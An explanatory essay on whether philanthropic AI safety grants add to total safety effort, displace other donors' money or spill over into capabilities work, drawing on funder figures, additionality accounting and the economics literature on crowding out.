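# Whether philanthropic AI safety funding adds to total effort or shifts capabilities work

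## What would it mean for an AI safety grant to add effort?

AI safety philanthropy is money that foundations and wealthy individuals give to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for research into how AI systems go wrong and how people can keep control of them, for policy work, and for courses and fellowships that bring people into the field. Donors now give more than a billion dollars a year, up from ten years ago, when a handful of them supported a few small groups.

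A grant's effect is a separate matter from its size. A foundation may give a research institute $10 million for staff, papers and computers and change very little, if another donor would have paid for them all anyway. The grant may also change more than the foundation intended, if some of the people trained with the money go on to build more powerful systems at an AI company.

### The terms

Safety work means research, policy work and training meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner. One project can be both, because safety work is defined by its purpose and capabilities work by its effect. For example, a method for making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably may reduce accidents and also make the chatbot a better product. A spillover is an effect on capabilities work that the donor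 did not seek when funding safety work. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. They employ both safety and capabilities researchers.

The terms for cause and effect come largely from the evaluation of public spending. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the donor had not made the grant. Additionality is the part of the outcome that would not have occurred without the grant. *Additionality Guide* (Dancer, 2014) explained how to estimate it for the Homes and Communities Agency, then the English public body for housing and regeneration. In one example, employment in an area rises from 8,000 to 20,000 jobs over ten years while a public programme runs. It would have reached 15,000 without the programme, so the programme added 5,000 of the 12,000 new jobs. If the area had been in decline and on course for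 5,000 jobs, the same final figure would have meant that the programme added 15,000.

The UK government has since withdrawn the Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* as no longer current, but the principle is still official practice. *The Green Book (2026)* requires officials to keep a "business as usual" option through to the final comparison and measure every other option against it. The jobs example applies fairly strongly to AI safety because the field is growing quickly. A grantee that doubled in size after a grant might have doubled without it.

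A grant can also lead others to spend less, which is called crowding out, or to spend more, which is called crowding in.

### Who gives, and how much

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Field-building grants pay for training, events, career advice and new organisations to bring more people into safety work. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research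 organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Coefficient Giving did not foresee how much its own AI giving would grow in 2026. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could absorb more money later. Six months later, AI giving was on course to reach almost three times the 2025 level. Estimates of what Coefficient Giving would have done if another donor had acted differently should therefore have wide margins of error.

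Manifund, an online platform for charitable projects, keeps a running tally of the rest of the field in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The figures below come from the bulletin as it stood on 1 November 2026, and the totals at the bottom are sums of its rows.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
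| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Sum of rows | about 570 | about 1,850 |

These numbers are rough, and Manifund describes many of them as best guesses. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own $351 million because Manifund adds up every grant on the public lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, which cover a slightly different set of work. The Longview figure comes from a target in hiring material that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had still not published a list of its grants in this area. Its programme covers biological and cyber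 defence and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models, so a stricter definition of safety work would lower its figure.

Some dollars are also counted twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants too, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. Manifund judges that this double counting does not change the overall picture. Multi-year commitments are a bigger problem for measuring effort, because a billion dollars committed in 2026 will not all pay for work done that year. Coefficient Giving plans to give more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, over two years, and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, over three.

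Even allowing for all that, giving has roughly tripled in a year, but it is still tiny compared with the technology industry's spending. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up five companies' 2026 capital spending plans, which cover data centres, chips and other infrastructure, to as much as $828 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the first four companies' spending at $720–740 billion for the year and over $210 billion in the third quarter. At that quarterly rate, the four companies spend as much in about twenty hours as philanthropists give to AI safety in a year.

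*AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four companies' capital spending has nearly tripled in two years. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold over the same period, so safety giving has risen faster in proportion but fallen further behind in dollars.

Capital spending is only a rough measure of capabilities work. Many of the new data centres will run existing products for paying customers, and the figures exclude the pay of the researchers who design new models. The philanthropic total excludes safety spending by companies and governments. A large gap between the two totals also doesn't prove that a particular grant adds anything, because one donor's $10 million can displace another's however much Amazon spends on chips.

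### Grantee, field and world

A grant can add to the effort of the grantee, the safety field or the world, and it may do so at one level but not another.

For the grantee, the test is whether the organisation does more than it would have done without the grant. This is hard to settle because many groups have several backers. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained that sum in commitments during 2025, with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters. The size of each donor's contribution does not show whether, without it, the others would have filled part of the gap or FAR.AI would have grown less.

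Here, the safety field means all safety work, whoever pays for it. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to an institute, and a second donor who had planned to give it $3 million decides it no longer needs the money. The institute gains only $7 million. If the second donor gives the $3 million to another safety group instead, the field still gains the full $10 million. If the second donor spends it on malaria nets, the field gains $7 million. Money can leave the field this way when a donor supports several causes. Coefficient Giving, which supports roughly a dozen causes including AI safety, says it has long tried to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money between its funds until an extra dollar does about as much good in any of them. If a new donor saves it money on one safety group, that money might go to another safety group, global health or farm animal welfare.

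A grant can also add effort at the grantee without adding any to the field. Coefficient Giving is looking for people to found new safety organisations, and it thinks that many of the best candidates work at frontier AI companies. If a safety researcher leaves a company for a new nonprofit and the company does not fill the post, the nonprofit has one more researcher but the field has the same number as before. The researcher may do better work at the nonprofit, as the funder hopes, in which case the grant has improved the field's work without adding to the number of people doing it.

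Public economists know this pattern well. Dancer gives the example of a scheme to build 50 homes on an old mill site where private builders would have built 20 anyway, so the scheme adds 30 homes on the site. But new homes there lead builders to put up fewer elsewhere in the area, and Dancer assumes this offsets 30 per cent of the homes built on the site, with or without the scheme. The area therefore gains 35 homes with the scheme and 14 without it, so the scheme adds 21.

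Capabilities work is counted at the third level, the world. A grant may enlarge an institute and the field, but one of the institute's trainees may then join a team that builds larger models, or one of its papers may help a company train them more cheaply. Whether the grant has reduced risk depends on how the extra safety work compares with the extra capabilities work, so a grant can add safety work at the first two levels without reducing risk.

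Timing complicates all of these comparisons. Dancer counts an activity as additional if the intervention makes it happen at all, or makes it happen earlier, on a larger scale or to a higher standard. Getting work done earlier may matter a great deal in AI safety. Coefficient Giving thinks that AI able to transform society may arrive within the next few years, and it expects a wave of new donors. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received now is worth more to them than money arriving in two years. If so, a grant can add effort even if a later donor would have paid for the same project. How much it adds depends on a forecast about AI, which financial accounts cannot provide.

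### The accounting

It is possible to put these considerations into one short calculation. The first part estimates how much more safety work gets done:

*Real safety effort added = grant × (1 − share others withdraw + share others add) × (1 − share absorbed by higher pay)*

The shares in the first bracket are fractions of the grant. "Others" means anyone who might pay for safety work, including companies and governments. The share withdrawn includes only money that leaves safety work altogether, not money that a donor moves from one safety group to another. The share added is crowding in, which donors sometimes try to arrange. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a joint grant-making scheme, on condition that other funders also put in $10 million.

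The last bracket converts money into work. If part of a bigger budget goes to paying existing researchers more, that part doesn't directly buy any extra research. Coefficient Giving openly encourages some grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talented staff. Those salaries add effort to the extent that they attract or keep people who would otherwise do something else.

The second part of the calculation sets the result against harm. It needs a break-even ratio: the number of units of capabilities work that would cancel the benefit of one unit of safety work. The grant is worthwhile if

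*real safety effort added × break-even ratio > capabilities effort the grant causes*

A ratio of 10 means that a dollar of safety work does enough good to make up for ten dollars of capabilities work. Nobody has measured the ratio. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, written for a programme that trains safety researchers, Kidd (2023) compared people instead of dollars and judged that one more typical participant working in safety would make up for 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers.

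The following example is purely illustrative. A donor gives $10 million. Other funders respond by withdrawing an amount equal to 30 per cent of the grant, or $3 million, from safety work, while some newcomers follow the donor's lead and add 10 per cent, or $1 million. Spending on safety therefore rises by $8 million. A quarter of that, $2 million, goes into higher pay for people who would have done the same work regardless. The real effort added is

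*$10 million × (1 − 0.3 + 0.1) × (1 − 0.25) = $6 million*

At a break-even ratio of 10, this $6 million can offset $60 million of capabilities work. Suppose that ordinary spillovers, such as a few trainees taking capabilities jobs and product teams using some of the published methods, amount to $1.5 million. The grant is then clearly worthwhile. Now add a 1 per cent chance that the grant helps to bring about something much larger, for example a new company that spends $10 billion on capabilities work. This adds an expected $100 million of capabilities work, which is more than the safety work can offset. If the ratio is 100 instead of 10, the grant is worthwhile again.

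| Case | Capabilities work the grant can offset | Expected capabilities work it causes | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 10, ordinary spillovers only | $60 million | $1.5 million | +$58.5 million |
| Ratio of 10, with a 1% chance of $10 billion | $60 million | $101.5 million | −$41.5 million |
| Ratio of 100, with a 1% chance of $10 billion | $600 million | $101.5 million | +$498.5 million |

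The UK government advises its officials to calculate "switching values", the point an assumption would have to reach before an option stopped being worth the money. With the 1 per cent chance included, the grant in this example switches from harmful to beneficial when the break-even ratio rises to about 17. With the ratio held at 10, it switches when the chance of the $10 billion outcome falls to roughly 0.6 per cent, or one in 170. A chance of one in 100 would therefore make the grant harmful and a chance of one in 300 would make it beneficial, but no one can tell those chances apart by looking at a grant application.

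Displacement, by contrast, would not make the sum negative in the case with only ordinary spillovers unless others withdrew a net 98 cents for every dollar of the grant. Below that level, crowding out makes a grant a poor use of money but not a harmful one. The worry that safety philanthropy is wasteful and the worry that it is harmful therefore depend on different terms of the calculation, and evidence about one has little bearing on the other.

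The calculation makes several simplifications. Dancer multiplies a similar chain of terms and cautions that this represents the relationship in its simplest form, since it implies that each adjustment applies equally to everything before it. Here, money that newcomers add might go mostly to computing power and hardly at all to pay, in which case using a single pay share would be wrong. The calculation also counts no benefit from money that leaves the field. The $3 million that other funders withdrew may have paid for malaria nets, which a donor who cares about malaria would want to count.

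An estimate of a grant's harm, like an estimate of its benefit, has to leave out what would have happened anyway. If a company would have been founded a year later without the grant, or if a rival would have hired the same engineers and bought the same chips, then the grant caused only the part of the $10 billion that would otherwise have been spent later or not at all.

A single ratio also treats every dollar of capabilities work as equally harmful, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt this. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward, but the effect on the conditional risk of catastrophe changes direction at a critical market size.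 Below that size, companies can expect to gain from reaching AGI, while above it they race even though they expect to lose by it. This is a result about a model, not about any actual company, but it means that extra resources can bring AGI sooner without making it more dangerous.

Dancer ranks investigating the particular case as the best way to choose the numbers, followed by carefully reading past evaluations. Using default values without thinking about where they came from is, in Dancer's words, "not adequate". The shares in the example above are made-up round figures that show how the parts fit together, and they should not serve as estimates for a real grant.

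### Three rival answers

There are three accounts of what AI safety funding does. One is that it adds to total effort. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called efforts to reduce AI risks "profoundly underfunded" and argued that new donors had an unusually good opportunity to make a difference. On this account, the field has more good projects than money or people to carry them out, so a new grant pays for work that would otherwise wait or never happen. It can also help the field grow, which lets it use later donors' money effectively. Others withdraw little effort in response to the grant, and a substantial share of it may add to the total.

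The second account is that grants displace other money. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, since accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Governments respond to visible danger, and existing donors look for gaps and move on when somebody else fills them. If any of these would have paid for the work anyway, a grant mostly changes who funds it, and it may leave a company with more to spend on capabilities. People who hold this view may still support safety philanthropy, but they tend to favour work that companies have little reason to do, such as advocacy for regulation or research that will not improve any current product.

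The third account is that the money accelerates AI development. The blogger henryaj notes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that people worried about AI risk helped to scale up language models at OpenAI and then to found Anthropic, which builds its own frontier models. Kidd reports a related criticism, that training programmes attract talented people who end up advancing capabilities. Those who hold this view can accept that safety grants pay for real safety work. But they argue that the same people, ideas and reputations also helped to create some of the companies now racing to build the most powerful systems, and that a few such consequences could outweigh the good done by many ordinary grants.

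## When one donor gives more, do others give less?

The standard economic theory of crowding out assumes that donors care how much a cause receives in total but not who pays for it, so they have a reason to give less whenever someone else gives more. Economists have tested the theory for decades, mostly by studying how private donations change when a government funds a charity. They know far less about how one foundation responds when another gives more, which is the usual situation in AI safety.

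### Donors who care only about the total

A public good is something that benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as clean air or a lower risk of disaster from AI. Suppose that a donor with wealth *w* gives *g* to a public good and keeps the rest, and that everyone else together gives *Z*. The donor chooses *g* to maximise

*ln(w − g) + ln(g + Z)*

The first term is the value of the money the donor keeps, and the second is the value of the total that the cause receives. The logarithms make each extra dollar worth less than the one before. The donor therefore gives until the money kept equals the total the cause receives, so w − g = g + Z, and

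*g = (w − Z)/2*

A donor with $100 gives $40 when others give a total of $20, so the cause receives $60. If others raise their total to $30, the donor gives $35 and the cause receives $65. The extra $10 from others adds only $5 to the cause because the donor gives $5 less.

Now suppose the extra 10 comes from a tax on the donor, which the government spends on the same cause. The donor has 90 left, the cause already has 30, and the donor's best gift is 30. The cause still receives 60, because the donor has cut the voluntary gift by the full amount of the tax.

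Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved a general version of this. When several people give to a single public good, moving income from one to another leaves the total unchanged, even if their tastes differ. Suppose the 20 in the example came from a second donor with the same preferences and wealth of 80. If 10 moves from the second donor to the first, the first gives 50 instead of 40, the second gives 10 instead of 20, and the total is still 60. Warr's proof requires that everyone who loses money was already giving at least as much as they lose. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that larger transfers change the total because they change who gives. If 30 moves instead of 10, the second donor has too little left to give anything, and the first, who now has 130, gives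 65.

The prediction is fairly accurate in the laboratory, at least for groups. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, an experimental test of Warr's theorem, found that moving income among group members did not change the group's total contribution, although individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts.

Money from outside the group does add something. Suppose there are *n* identical donors, each with wealth *w*, and an outsider gives *D*. Each donor still gives until the money they keep equals the total. Adding up these *n* conditions gives

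*total = (nw + D)/(n + 1)*

With n donors, an outside dollar therefore adds 1/(n + 1) dollars, which is 50 cents with one donor, 25 cents with three and 10 cents with nine. In a larger group, each donor cuts back less, but the group as a whole cuts back more. For example, nine donors with $100 each will give $10 each without outside help, for a total of $90. If an outsider gives $10, they cut their gifts to $9 each, and the total rises to $91. Displacement continues until the outsider gives $100. By then all nine have stopped giving, so every further outside dollar adds a full dollar.

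The 50 cents in the one-donor case comes from assuming that the donor weights the cause and everything else equally. With a weight of α on the cause and 1 − α on the rest, the donor aims for a total of α(w + Z), so an outside dollar adds α dollars to the total. The donor would also give away a share α of any extra wealth. The two numbers match because donors of this kind treat other people's gifts as if they were added to their own income, as Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) explain in *Why Do People Give?*. Someone who would give away only 5 cents of an extra dollar of income will therefore cut their own gift by 95 cents when a stranger gives a dollar.

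The theory predicts a lot of displacement, and it has other implications that are hard to reconcile with ordinary charity. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the theory the fraction of people who give should shrink to zero as the population grows, since nearly everyone can leave the giving to others. In reality, a great many people give small sums to very large charities.

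### Warm glow

Andreoni's explanation was that people also benefit from the act of giving. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) calls this benefit a warm glow, and lists guilt, sympathy and social pressure among other possible motives. Someone else's gift gives a donor no warm glow, so it is only a partial substitute for the donor's own.

We can add warm glow to the small model as a third term, ln(g), which depends only on the donor's own gift. The solutions are then less tidy, but the same three situations are still easy to compare.

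| Situation | Donor's wealth | Others give | Donor gives, no warm glow | Total, no warm glow | Donor gives, with warm glow | Total, with warm glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Outsiders give 10 more | 100 | 30 | 35 | 65 | 62.6 | 92.6 |
| The extra 10 is a tax on the donor | 90 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 56.1 | 86.1 |

With warm glow, the donor gives about 12 cents less for each extra dollar from outsiders, compared with 50 cents less without it. When the dollar comes from a tax on the donor, the donor gives about 77 cents less, compared with a full dollar less without warm glow. The donor's preferences are the same in both cases, but the tax also makes the donor poorer, and a poorer donor gives less. This difference matters when interpreting laboratory experiments on crowding out, which usually take the money from the participant, whereas a foundation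 is no poorer after another foundation makes a grant.

Even for one person, the amount of crowding out depends on how much others already give. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues gave each participant in an experiment $40 and paired them with a child whose home had been through a serious fire. A foundation had promised a set sum to buy the child books, and participants could add to it. The researchers set the foundation's contribution, and nobody else was paying for the books, so each participant's gift decided the final total. When the foundation's contribution was low, raising it at the participant's expense crowded out gifts almost completely. When it was already high, the crowding out was incomplete. The researchers had predicted this because once a child has plenty of books, one more matters less, and warm glow makes up more of the reason to give.

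Donors may also prefer different public goods. Chung (2024) models this in *Differentiated Public Goods* and finds that it too can explain why government contributions do not displace private ones dollar for dollar. Warr had already noted that the original proof doesn't extend directly to people who give to two or more separate public goods.

### Gifts as signals

None of this would make donors give *more* when someone else does. They would do so only if the first gift changed what they believe or what the charity can do.

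Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, describes two ways a large gift can lead others to give. If the donor has looked into the charity, less informed donors can take the gift as a sign that the charity is probably good, and they can take a government grant the same way. A large early gift can also assure others that a project will go ahead. If a charity needs $10 million for a building and no single donor can cover it, everyone may hold back for fear that the charity won't raise the full amount. Fundraisers deal with this by collecting about 30 per cent of the target from a few large donors before they announce the campaign.

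The signalling account implies that grants should matter most for charities that people know little about. Heutel's *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* used a large set of nonprofit tax returns and found strong evidence that government grants attract private donations. The relationship was stronger among younger charities, which have had less time to build a reputation.

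### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, pooled earlier research on government funding and private gifts. About two-thirds of the estimates were negative, which indicates crowding out, and a third were positive. The results differed sharply by method. In experiments, each extra dollar of government support was associated with an average fall of $0.64 in private donations. In studies using other kinds of data, it was associated with an average rise of $0.06.

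*Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, reports a fairly precise experimental figure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 58 to 70 cents. A well-known experiment by Bolton and Katok illustrates what this figure measures. Some participants had $18 while the person they could give to had $2, and others had $15 while the recipient had $5. Anyone who cared only about the final split and would have given at least $3 in the first case should have given $3 less in the second. The actual drop was about 74 per cent of that $3.

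Participants in a design like this know exactly how much the other person already has, but real donors mostly don't. De Wit and colleagues cite several surveys in which donors knew very little about the government funding of the charities they supported. How much people cut their donations depends heavily on whether they notice the other money. *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a review by Bredtmann and Martínez Flores for IZA World of Labor, describes one set of experiments in which people barely cut their donations when the source of a charity's outside funding wasn't made apparent, but cut them dollar for dollar when told that it came from a tax on their own money. The review also describes a study of American states that used lottery revenue to fund education, which found that private donations to education fell by 8 per cent, partly because some states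 advertised what the lottery was paying for.

Studies outside the laboratory have a bias in the other direction. After a hurricane, the government and the public both give more to the Red Cross, so grants and donations rise together even if each grant displaces some donations. Economists try to correct for this with an instrument, meaning something that changes the grants a charity receives without otherwise affecting its donors. When Payne used total government payments to individuals in each state as the instrument in a 1998 study, the estimate of crowding out went from zero to around 50 per cent. Much of the average rise of six cents may therefore come from events that led the government and the public to give more at the same time.

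Statistical errors may also explain some of the spread in the results. Bekkers and colleagues ran automatic checks on published research on giving and found at least one statistical error in 46 per cent of the papers they could check, according to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*. In 13 per cent, the error changed whether a result counted as statistically significant, usually in favour of the paper's hypothesis.

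### Charities that stop asking

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, looked at how charities, and not just donors, react to government grants. They used American tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 charities, mostly in housing, food, employment and other social services, with instrumental variables to deal with the hurricane problem. A government grant of $1,000 reduced private donations by $727.

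In the authors' preferred estimate, donors' own reaction to the grant caused none of this drop. They gave $45 more, as they might if they took the grant as a sign of quality. But the charity cut its fundraising budget by $137, which cost it $772 in donations. Counting the money saved on fundraising, the $1,000 grant left the charity with $410 more to spend on its work.

Charities in the sample raised over $5 for each dollar they spent on fundraising, so cutting back on it looks like a mistake. Andreoni and Payne suggest several reasons why charities do so anyway. Managers tend to dislike fundraising and would rather put the effort into services, and watchdog groups mark charities down for high fundraising costs. Many charities also set a target for the year and stop when they reach it. If this is right, a funder can prevent much of the displacement by requiring grantees to keep up their fundraising.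 Such a rule would achieve little if donors were choosing to give less.

The result depends partly on which organisations the authors count. When they leave out some groups, donors' own withdrawals explain up to 30 per cent of the crowding out. The authors also dropped about four-fifths of their initial 41,442 charities, mainly because those charities never reported any grants, donations or fundraising costs, so the estimate applies to charities that actively ask for money. Charities don't respond this way everywhere. De Wit and colleagues mention German research in which organisations that lost government funding found it increasingly hard to raise other income, whereas American and Canadian charities stepped up their fundraising.

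The Canadian data are the most relevant to AI safety because they separate individuals from institutions. Andreoni reports that crowding out in Canada was close to 100 per cent of the grant, and that people who gave directly gave somewhat more. Income from fundraising events, such as gala dinners, and gifts from other charities both fell, according to Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*. Canadian law counts private foundations as charities, so this is some evidence that institutional donors pull back when ordinary donors don't. It doesn't show where they sent the money instead.

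### Grants and names that attract money

Comparing charities that applied for the same grant isolates the grant's effect better than comparing charities in general. Andreoni, Payne and Smith studied more than 5,000 applications to a UK National Lottery programme for projects costing over £60,000, all made between 2002 and 2005. A panel of citizens scored each application, then met to choose the winners, and sometimes funded a charity with a slightly lower score than one it rejected. The researchers compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed after the decision.

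Winners' total income rose significantly, so the grants did not completely displace other funding, and Andreoni thinks the data suggest crowding in. The evidence was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year, and the effect lasted well beyond the year of the award. IZA World of Labor more cautiously describes small crowding-in effects among medium-sized charities.

This evidence has two limitations. The study tracks the applicants' income, so if a winner attracts a donor who would otherwise have supported a similar charity, the donation counts as crowding in even though the cause has gained nothing. Also, the rejected applicants don't show exactly what would have happened without the lottery, because other funders may step in to help a good charity that just missed out. This would make the grant look less effective than it was.

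*How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (Karlan and List, 2012) provides evidence that a donor's identity affects how much others give. Karlan and List ran a fundraising experiment with an international development charity that offered to match donations. The charity raised more when it named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the matching money than when it described the source as an anonymous donor. The difference was largest among people who had previously given to other poverty charities that the Gates Foundation supports.

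Karlan and List draw on two further fundraising experiments and a survey experiment to argue that the Gates Foundation's name works as a signal of quality, though they do not rule out other explanations. Both groups received an offer of matching money, so the comparison isolates the effect of the name. It doesn't show whether a Gates Foundation grant without a match would raise or lower other people's gifts.

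### Whether appeals raise giving or move it around

Most of these studies track money going to particular charities and cannot show whether it came from other good causes. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) used unusually complete records from 107,559 people who held giving accounts with the Charities Aid Foundation in Britain. The records give the exact date of each of 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities over five years. The study examined giving after six national appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella body for thirteen large relief charities.

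In the first five weeks after an appeal, weekly donations to the committee and its members were 381 per cent above their usual level. Over twenty weeks they were about 71 per cent higher. Donations to other charities also rose, by 10 per cent, in the first five weeks, but then fell below normal, leaving no net change over the twenty weeks. Total giving was almost 7 per cent higher. If the relief charities' extra donations had all come from other charities, those charities would have lost 4.5 per cent, which is inconsistent with the data.

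The early rise in gifts to other charities came only from people who also gave to disaster relief, so increased advertising by those other charities is unlikely to explain it. Donations to one category, health charities, were 5 per cent lower over the twenty weeks. The researchers also looked at two large annual telethons. Gifts to the telethon charities and to other charities both rose afterwards, and gifts to the other charities did not later fall.

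Just over half the account holders ranked in the top tenth of British donors by amount given. Their giving to one cause did not come out of a fixed budget, at least over a few months. But an appeal is not quite the same as another donor's gift, because it asks people for money and tells them about a new disaster, while a large grant from somebody else may lead them to think the problem is already being dealt with.

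### A few large, well-informed donors

De Wit and colleagues say that little research examines how foundations, businesses, households and governments respond to one another's funding, compared with the large literature on government grants and private donors. AI safety has about a dozen sizeable funders, one of which provides more than half the money, and the larger ones employ staff to follow the field. The average results above therefore need some adjusting to apply to AI safety.

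Donors are more likely to give less when they know what others are giving. One reason that donors outside the laboratory respond so little to government grants is that they haven't heard about them, but a professional grantmaker deciding whether to renew support for a research group would usually know about its other funding. The average rise in giving of six cents is therefore a weak guide to AI safety. The average fall of 64 cents in the laboratory is also a poor guide, because experimenters typically take the money from the participants, while a new donor to AI safety takes nothing from the existing ones. In the small model, taking no money from the existing donor was enough to reduce that donor's withdrawal from 77 cents to 12 cents with warm glow, and from a dollar to 50 cents without it.

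Grantmakers may feel less warm glow than individual donors, since they usually give away other people's money and have to justify their choices by results. That would put them closer to the 50 cents. But a foundation may want credit for backing a successful project, and credit, like warm glow, depends on the foundation making the gift itself. None of the studies above measured either motive in foundations.

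What a foundation can fund may matter more than its motives. The money that the donor "keeps" in the small model could also be money for other causes. Suppose a foundation has a budget of 100 and values AI safety and global health equally. If others already give 20 to AI safety and nothing to global health, it gives 40 to AI safety and 60 to global health. If a new donor then adds 10 to AI safety, the foundation moves 5 to global health, so AI safety gains only half of the new donor's money. A foundation that can give only to AI safety can't shift money to another cause, although it may save the money for a later year.

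Donors also disagree about what AI safety needs. The full theory of displacement applies to a single public good, and a funder who wants stricter regulation has little reason to give less when someone else funds a technical laboratory. Two funders with the same views and list of promising grantees are much more likely to displace each other's giving.

A large funder with its own experts probably learns little from a competitor's grant, but a wealthy newcomer may learn a lot. The British and American results also suggest that small and young organisations benefit most. On that evidence, a first grant to an unknown safety group is more likely to attract other money than a fifth grant to an established one. This is an inference from ordinary charities, which mostly raise money from the public.

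The fundraising effect may carry over to AI safety more easily, because it doesn't depend on what donors know or feel. A research group that has approached five funders may well stop after two say yes, especially if its director writes the applications and would rather be doing research. As in the American data, the group then receives less from others than it could have. A study of the grantee alone would count this as crowding out, even if the other three funders gave their money to other safety groups.

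Displacement can also affect people who have never given. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of the theory, derives the minimum wealth at which a person becomes a contributor when everyone has the same preferences. In the small model without warm glow, a potential donor with wealth of 100 gives nothing once others give 100. Similarly, a year in which AI safety received a billion dollars could persuade a newcomer that the field has enough money. Comparing existing donors' gifts before and after would not reveal this effect.

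## Do the funders of AI safety displace one another?

Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so most other donors choose among groups that it already funds or could fund. When another donor pays for something that Coefficient Giving would have paid for anyway, the group is no better off, and Coefficient Giving keeps the money it would have spent. The effect of the gift then depends on how Coefficient Giving uses that money.

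### The next-best grant

Suppose a safety institute has a budget gap and a small donor fills it. Let *v* be the good that a dollar does at the institute, *m* the good that a dollar does in Coefficient Giving's next-best grant, and *p* the chance that Coefficient Giving would have filled the gap itself. Each dollar from the small donor then adds

*(1 − p) × v + p × m*

If a dollar does three times as much good at the institute as in the next-best grant, and there is an 80 per cent chance that Coefficient Giving would have funded the institute anyway, the donor's dollar does 1.4 times as much good as the next-best grant. If the chance is 20 per cent, it does 2.6 times as much. If the two grants are equally good, displacement does not reduce the good the donor's dollar does.

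Adding a million dollars to a budget of a billion barely changes which projects Coefficient Giving can afford, so *m* is roughly the value of the weakest grant it still approves. That grant may be outside AI safety, since Coefficient Giving moves money between causes. Its published threshold for global health is a year of healthy life per $100, so a displaced million dollars would buy about 10,000 such years. A donor who cares only about AI would count that shift to global health as a loss.

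Alternatively, the money may sit unspent for a while. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff time is the main thing preventing it from scaling its impact. If nobody has time to investigate another grant, freeing up a million dollars does little good this year.

### The claim that outside money goes further

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. If Good Ventures were willing and able to fund every good project, the ratio would be close to one, because it would already have funded anything much better than its marginal grant. The claim therefore holds only if Good Ventures leaves some good projects unfunded.

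Coefficient Giving declines to fund some groups. Its example is conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy but may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. Other groups need money from other funders. An organisation working on European policy, for instance, benefits from having identifiably European funders. Coefficient Giving also admits it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more productive, and says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of this research.

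Benjamin Todd reached a similar view in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* around the start of 2025, after helping to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He guessed that groups in categories Good Ventures avoided could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did. The fund's round gave away more than $19 million, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, but still left funding gaps.

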